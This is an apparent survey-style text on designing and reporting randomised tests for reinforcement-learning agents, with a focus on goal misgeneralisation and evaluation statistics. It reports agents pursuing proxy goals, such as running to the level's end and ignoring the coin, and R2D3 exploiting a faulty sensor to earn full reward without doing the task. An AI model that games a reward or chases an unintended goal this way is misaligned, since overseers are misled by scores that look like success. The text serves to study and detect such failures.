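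Even if the generator occasionally separates the two features, the difference between the policies may not show in the average score. With the key elsewhere in 1% of rooms, the wall policy's success rate falls from 98% to about 97%, and chance alone can easily produce a gap that size in a test of 1,000 rooms. But in the roughly ten rooms where the key is away from the red wall, the key policy succeeds nearly every time and the wall policy almost never does.

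### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun has a similar flaw. Its seeds vary the obstacles and enemies, but according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent always starts on the far left and the coin is always on the far right. The agents that solved about 98% of new levels could have done so by heading for the coin or just for the end of the level.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles and reached the end, but it generally ignored the coin and collected it only by accident. The paper's 2022 revision calls this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the agent uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

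The success rate alone can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. However, a script that moved and jumped to the right with no input from the screen got it in 55.50%, and the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible, and its agent earned almost the same reward as before, so the coin evidently had little influence on where the agent went.

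A little variety in training can greatly reduce this failure. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ran past it less often as the share rose. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent the failure (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. Agents trained this way also collected coins much further left.

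"Heading for the end of the level" was also ambiguous, because the agent could have been looking for the wall there or moving as far right as it could. Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right every time, so it was following a direction rather than looking for the wall.

### Following a partner to the wrong places

The 3D case involves much more variation. *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* describes a world in which an agent earns +1 for entering the correct next sphere in a sequence and −1 for entering a wrong one. The terrain, the obstacles, the spheres' positions and colours, and the correct order all vary between episodes. The agent doesn't know the order, and with five spheres it has a one in twelve chance of guessing it. In training, a scripted partner sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order and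 then disappeared, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

This agent can't have succeeded by memorising levels. For one group of test tasks with obstacles, *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* estimates that there are 9 × 10²² possible layouts, of which training could have included at most 2,500. But the partner knew the way in every episode.

Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. Over 100 test episodes, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it could in principle have responded to the penalties by trying another order. It had probably never needed to do this in training while a partner was present.

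Koch and colleagues designed their CoinRun test to produce a failure, whereas this agent came from another team's work on imitation. However, its training may have encouraged it to follow, because it also had to predict its partner's relative position. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow.

### Incompetence, another goal or a faulty world

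An agent can also do badly in a changed scene because its skills do not carry over. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. R2D3's use of the faulty sensor in Wall Sensor Stack is a separate case, because the agent did everything the reward required.

| Failure | Example | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | Sphere agent with flipped observations | Gets stuck | Probably near zero |
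| Competent pursuit of another goal | Sphere agent with a misleading partner | Navigates well to the wrong spheres | Far below random |
| Use of a flaw in every scene | R2D3 with the faulty sensor | Opens the door without stacking anything | Full reward |

These failures need different remedies. An agent that gets lost needs more varied training, one that follows the wrong feature needs scenes where following that feature makes it fail, and a faulty sensor needs repair.

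Koch and colleagues also tested a formal way to separate incompetence from the pursuit of another goal. It compares the probability of a path if the agent is heading for some square on a grid with its probability if the agent follows a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after the starting position changed. The paths came from scripts, not trained agents, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

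The definition also leaves open how badly an agent must do to count as failing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward. In CoinRun, a score of 59% is only 3.5 percentage points above the blind script's 55.5%.

### Can any test rule out every shortcut?

One objection to such testing is that no finite set of randomised factors can exclude every shortcut. For any list of test scenes, some possible policy behaves perfectly in all of them and badly everywhere else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the related point that if the training cases fit both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new cases.

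Experimenters also can't list everything that stays fixed. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the fixed feature was the length of the episode, which a designer who randomised every position and colour could easily have overlooked. Agents in a grid world collected apples for reward and picked up shields to protect themselves against monsters. In the 25-step episodes used for training, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. When episodes lasted 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

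The objection is correct about what is possible, but it doesn't show what is likely. Policies that fit the training scenes are not all equally likely to result from training. In CoinRun, many policies would collect coins in the last fifth of the level and ignore them elsewhere, yet the trained agents went for coins everywhere. Shah and colleagues accept that their examples are little evidence of how common goal misgeneralisation is, because they built many of them to demonstrate it. They suggest measuring how often changing a feature that was fixed in training causes this failure.

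Experimenters can make dangerous shortcuts less likely by varying suspect features independently, searching for levels where the agent fails, or examining what the agent has learned, but they cannot rule out all of them.

### Separating suspected features

A scene that separates two features can show which one a particular agent follows. A simple version removes the target, as in the LIBERO test with the salad dressing. Another version puts both features in the scene but in different places, which gives the agent a choice between them.

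In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in two-dimensional mazes to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent chooses A over B as

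1 / (1 + exp(−(score(A) − score(B)))).

This model, with scores fitted to three quarters of the data, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so experimenters may not need to test every pair. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, so an agent's behaviour in its latest task doesn't fully reveal what it will pursue elsewhere.

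Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow gem, and it then consistently chose a yellow star over a red gem, which looks like a preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed between runs. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the agents chose the gem. When the line was green instead, many chose the line, though others still chose the gem.

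The likely explanation is that the agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow line appears in both the red and the green one. An agent that learned to find the line in the green channel sees a green line there exactly as it saw the yellow one. An agent that uses the red channel can't see the green line on a black background, but it can see the yellow gem. Asking whether agents follow colour or shape was therefore partly the wrong question, though the choice of channel doesn't explain all the differences between agents.

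Changing only the seed can change what an agent learns to follow, so testing one trained agent gives little evidence about agents trained with other seeds. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

Scenes that separate the possible goals can also help to correct an agent. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore, without reward, 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved. Their company's proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side. A person chose the coin, and after training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

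### Searching for levels where the agent fails

A program can search for failures without anyone first suspecting a particular feature. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for difficult layouts in 3D first-person mazes. Agents whose average performance matched people's still failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. Mazes that caused one agent to fail often caused others to fail too, including agents with quite different networks.

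A guided search can find failures much faster than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a guided search needed a median of 5 episodes to find a track on which a simulated car crashed, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For a simulated humanoid, the medians were 33 and about 110,000. A test of 1,000 random episodes has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs only once in 110,000.

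A search of this kind finds failures but not their causes. An agent may fail in a simple maze because it can't turn a certain corner or because it is following the wrong landmark, and experimenters have to test it in further scenes to find out which.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether adversarial search during training prevents goal misgeneralisation. In one of their three grid-world tasks, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. The search looks for levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret only in levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The program keeps these levels and trains the agent on them more often.

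They also prove that ordinary randomisation can fail. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can lose at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, it can accept this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. Perfect regret-based training would avoid this, because it could concentrate on the separating levels and make the loss large.

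Ordinary randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation in two tasks until about 10% of levels separated the goals, and in the third until about 1% did. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to find it. The most advanced of these methods performed well in all three tasks even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals, but it needed the exact maximum return for each level.

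When that method had to estimate the best return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary randomisation in a task with keys and chests. The search also can't help if the generator never makes a separating level and the program can't create one by editing others. It would miss a flaw like the one in R2D3's sensor, because an agent that gets full reward by exploiting a fault has almost no regret.

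### Looking inside the agent

Examining what an agent has learned can reveal a shortcut before anyone designs a scene to expose it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about what it observes. The agent consistently solved a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved. Because the tree was small enough for a person to read, inspecting it showed that the agent had essentially learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, without looking for the goal.

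Examining only one part of a neural network can mislead. PPO trains a second output, the *critic*, alongside the policy to estimate future reward. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 CoinRun images and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference, while being near the end of the level raised them. This correctly suggested that the agent was not pursuing the coin. But someone who had looked only at the critic would also have expected the agent to stop just before the end wall, where the estimates were highest, and it instead ran through the wall when it could.

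Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language-model agent and recovered its position, the goal's location and planned sequences of actions. The study also tested the agent in altered environments, which matters because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. The wall policy's network, for example, might well record where the key is. An experimenter would have to change that record and see whether the agent goes somewhere else to find out whether the agent uses it, much as Singh and Kanjilal did when they swapped the positions in RageVLA's list of objects.

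## How should a randomised test be designed and reported?

A good randomised test uses levels that the agent has not trained on, varied in ways the experimenters chose in advance. It also reports how well people and an agent acting at random would do on the same levels. The most demanding requirement is to train enough separate agents to tell a better method from a lucky run, and published studies often train too few.

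### A protocol for one task

Suppose the task takes place in a 3D room 10 metres square. Two keys of different colours lie on the floor, and the locked door matches one of them in colour. The agent has to take the matching key to the door and collect the apple behind it. Trying the wrong key ends the episode. Because there are two keys, the agent has to match colours as well as handle objects, as in Push Blocks and Remember Sensor. An agent that does everything else perfectly but picks a key at random will succeed half the time.

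Before training, the experimenters list the randomised factors and hold back part of some ranges.

| Factor | In training | Only in tests | Changes the right actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's start pose | Anywhere, facing any way | – | Yes |
| Distance from matching key to door | 1 to 6 metres | 7 to 9 metres | Yes |
| Crates in the way | 0 to 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Colour of door and matching key | Red, blue, green or yellow | – | Yes, it decides which key to take |
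| Wall material | 40 materials | 10 others | No |
| Lamp brightness | 50 to 100% | 30% | No |

Only variation in the factors marked "yes" can stop an agent from succeeding with a stored list of actions, so using 40 wall materials would not help if the keys never moved. The experimenters also keep one combination out of training, where a yellow key is never more than 3 metres from its door, and test it separately by placing the key 4 to 6 metres away. All other factors vary independently, so the agent cannot infer the key's position from the walls or crates. The room's size and the number of keys never change, and the experimenters should report this because the results will not be evidence about rooms that differ in either respect.

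Next, the experimenters split the seeds, for example 100,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The training set is large because agents in the CoinRun study needed 64,000 training mazes before they did almost as well on new mazes as on those they had trained on. The experimenters should choose the test seeds before training, because otherwise they could favour rooms that suit their agent, even without meaning to. They should also check for nearly identical rooms across the three sets, since different seeds can produce them.

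Random placement will make some rooms impossible to complete. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a grid maze with randomly placed blocks, where some layouts have no solution and others are trivially easy. In the key-and-door room, crates could block all access to a key. A script with access to every object's position can check each room by steering the agent through it, using only the agent's own controls. If the script fails, the generator replaces the room with a new one. This filter removes crowded rooms more often than empty ones, so the experimenters should report how many it removed. The script's completion times also help them set a fair time limit.

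The experimenters take 400 ordinary rooms from the test seeds and change one factor at a time, starting from the original rooms each time. They repaint the rooms in one test, dim the lamp in another, move the keys in a third, and so on. They then make all the changes together, because the combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses, as the tests in repainted houses showed.

About 20 people should play a sample of every version, using the same images and controls as the agent. If they can't tell red from green at 30% brightness, the dim rooms aren't a fair test. The experimenters also need scores for an agent that acts at random and for one trained without a camera, since a blind agent can do surprisingly well in some navigation tasks.

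### Which policy, and compared with what?

Keshari showed in September 2026 that leaving out the random agent can make results very misleading. The study used eight two-dimensional Procgen games, but the same problem can arise in 3D. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels per game, with six training runs for each game, and tested them on 100 held-out levels. A random agent played the same selection of levels under the same procedure, and its average return is the *random floor*.

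PPO's network assigns each possible action a probability. In a test, the program can *sample*, choosing each action with its assigned probability, or be *greedy*, always taking the most probable action. These are the held-out scores of the same trained agents under both rules.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
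| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the agents scored five times the random floor with sampled actions but about half the floor with greedy ones, probably because a greedy agent can get stuck. If it is facing a rock and "left" has a probability of 40%, more than any other action, it will press left for as long as the image stays the same. A sampling agent with the same probabilities has about a 0.01% chance of pressing left ten times in a row.

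Keshari tested another explanation. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect, so the probability of the direction an agent favours could be split between them, leaving a different action with the highest probability. But adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the top one didn't help, and the Miner score was 0.47.

Sampling isn't always better, as FruitBot shows. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is. An agent may do best to act predictably in a maze like those it trained on and to explore at random in an unfamiliar one. Experimenters should state which rule they used to choose actions and apply it to training and test levels. The choice matters less for Q-learning agents such as R2D3, because they learn to take the action with the highest estimated value.

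Researchers often don't seem to make this choice deliberately. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents, but nine of them never explicitly set the rule for choosing actions for evaluation. Six of the projects also reported a running average collected during training, which mixes results from several versions of the agent. Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong.

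The floor also helps show when a generalisation gap is small only because an agent learned almost nothing. With greedy actions, the CoinRun agents scored 3.76 on training levels and 3.57 on new ones, a gap of 0.19. But the random agent scored 2.94 and 3.28 on the same levels, and neither difference from this floor was statistically clear. With sampled actions, the gap was 0.02, but both scores were well above the floor.

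Each Heist level is worth either 10 points or nothing, so the scores imply that the sampling agents completed about 29% of new levels and the random agent about 32%. Longer training, with more copies of the game running in parallel, raised the score on training levels to 6.94, against a floor of 3.54. The agents had clearly learned something about the training levels, but they scored 3.00 on new levels, still indistinguishable from the floor of 3.15.

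These agents were weak, and most trained for only 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million, so better ones may depend less on the action rule. Beating the random floor is also a weak test. In the original Procgen benchmark, an agent trained with the screen hidden scores about 5 in CoinRun, only slightly less than the 5.72 that Keshari's agents scored with it visible. This is another reason to include a blind agent in the key-and-door test.

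### How many episodes?

Gulcehre and colleagues counted a Hard-Eight agent as successful if it collected the apple in at least 75% of its final 25 episodes, which means at least 19. Nineteen successes are compatible with quite different underlying success rates. A standard way to calculate the range is the *Wilson interval*, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot training trials. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of episodes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

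[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.76 and n = 25, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.837 ± 0.184) / 1.154, or about 57% to 89%. An agent with a true success rate of 60% has a 7% chance of passing the Hard-Eight criterion, and one with a true success rate of 85% has a 7% chance of failing it.

The interval narrows slowly. If the agent keeps succeeding in 76% of episodes, four times as many episodes make it about half as wide.

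| Episodes | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 57% to 89% |
| 100 | 76 | 67% to 83% |
| 400 | 304 | 72% to 80% |
| 1,600 | 1,216 | 74% to 78% |

Even 25 successes in 25 episodes give an interval of 87% to 100% for the true success rate. Comparing two agents takes more episodes. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per agent.

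### Repeated levels are not new evidence

These calculations assume that every episode is an independent draw. If an agent plays the same five rooms 200 times each, it plays 1,000 episodes, but the experimenters learn about only five rooms. If both the agent and the simulator are deterministic, the repeats add no information.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the general case for language models that answer each test question several times. The same statistics apply to agents that play each level several times. With L levels and K episodes on each, the variance of the average score is

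(V_levels + V_chance / K) / L,

where V_levels measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between levels, and V_chance is the average variance between attempts at the same level. More repeats shrink only the second term.

In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives V_levels = 1/12 and V_chance = 1/6. For 1,000 episodes, the formula gives these margins of error.

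| Levels × episodes on each | 95% margin, percentage points | Equivalent number of independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 200 | ±25 | 15 |
| 25 × 40 | ±12 | 71 |
| 100 × 10 | ±6 | 250 |
| 1,000 × 1 | ±3 | 1,000 |

So a thousand episodes in five rooms give about as much information as one episode in each of 15 rooms. A generator can make new rooms with almost no effort, so there is rarely a good reason to reuse a room.

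Comparisons are more precise when different agents are tested on the same rooms, or one agent is tested on two versions of each room. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of 400 ordinary rooms and 80% of 400 repainted ones. If the two sets of rooms are unrelated, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about ±4.9 points. If they are the same rooms and the results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about ±3.5 points. Matching that margin with unrelated sets would take nearly twice as many rooms.

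Researchers should also record the seed used to generate the rooms. Procgen selects new test levels each time unless the user fixes the selection. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three such selections, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who used only one selection could therefore have found the difference significant or not, depending on the levels selected.

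### One trained agent is one result

If the claim is about a training method, each training run counts as one observation, even if the resulting agent is tested in a million rooms. R2D3 succeeded in one of five runs on Wall Sensor Stack, which gives a Wilson interval of 4% to 62% for the method's chance of producing a successful agent. Three successes in five give an interval of 23% to 88%.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading results from a few runs can be. They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly picked small groups of runs to see what a smaller study would have reported. The median score across games, a common summary, varied so much that reliable results needed about 50 to 100 runs, while most studies used 3 to 10. On the Procgen games, they estimated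 that UCB-DrAC had a 40 to 50% chance of beating an older method, PLR, on a randomly chosen game, although its developers had claimed an improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from a *stratified bootstrap*, which works as follows:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the overall score from these runs.
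3. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In their tests, this gave good intervals with 10 runs, but the intervals were too narrow with 3. For the overall score, they recommend the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median.

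This advice is designed for suites of many tasks and is less useful for the single key-and-door task. An interquartile mean would have almost entirely hidden R2D3's one success on Wall Sensor Stack. With one task and ten runs, it's better to show all ten scores, so readers can tell ten mediocre agents from five excellent ones and five that never learned.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn against comparing one method's best score during training with another's final score. On their Atari benchmark, such a comparison had made a method called CURL look better than an older one that was probably superior.

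Ten runs may still be too few to rank similar methods. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, finds that reliably identifying the best method can take hundreds to thousands of runs per method on each task. The Colosseum, a robot benchmark, evaluates hundreds of test sets but uses only one training seed and one evaluation seed per method, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). It can show how one trained robot reacts to many changes, but not whether a robot from another training run would react the same way.

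For the key-and-door task, a reasonable plan is ten training runs, each tested once in 400 rooms of every type. There are seven types: the ordinary rooms, five single changes (including the yellow key) and the combined change. At 1,000 steps per episode, testing takes 2.8 million steps per agent, less than 0.03% of the 10 billion steps for which R2D3 trained on each task. Using fewer test rooms therefore reduces the total compute very little, while each extra training run adds substantially to it.

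### What wider randomisation costs

Agents find it harder to learn from more varied scenes, which is a reason not to widen every range as far as possible. Kirk and colleagues note that an agent often needs much more experience when randomisation is stronger. One remedy is to train an agent on mildly altered images first, then train a second network to copy it on strongly altered ones. Another is to widen the ranges gradually as the agent improves. If an agent trained on wide ranges does badly, its training score helps show whether it failed to generalise or never learned the task.

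Wider ranges also make levels vary more in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of rooms where the key is near the door and 55% of rooms where it is far away. It will score 75% if the two kinds are equally common, but 87% if the key is near the door in four rooms out of five. Readers can therefore learn little from a single average unless the experimenters also publish the mix of rooms, and preferably the score for each kind. Tan and colleagues warn that C-Procgen's many settings could make studies hard to compare for this reason.

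They also point out that levels with longer episodes contribute more training data. If episodes with far rooms take three times as many steps as those with near rooms, and both are equally common, three quarters of the training data will come from episodes with far rooms.

Finally, a test becomes less reliable when researchers use it too often. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an agent on 100 fresh levels each, and every version has a true success rate of 76%. By luck alone, the best version will score about 84% on average. Something similar happens with training seeds. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), the best settings found for Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed pendulum, did more than four times worse on new seeds than on the tuning seeds.

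Researchers can avoid this by tuning on some tasks or levels and testing on others, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that using separate games for each has become less common. The RoboEval Challenge, a 2026 robotics competition, publishes its test seeds but forbids tuning on them, and the organisers rerun the top entries on unpublished seeds before giving out awards. The winning entrant had little reason to break the rule because fresh random seeds are easy to generate, and *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026) describes making every decision on them.

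Fresh seeds don't stop a team from tuning its agent to a held-out *range*, however. If the key-and-door team keeps whichever version does best at 30% brightness, it has tuned its agent for dim rooms, even if every test uses a new room. The team should therefore save at least one kind of change, such as the 7-to-9-metre distances, for a single test at the end.
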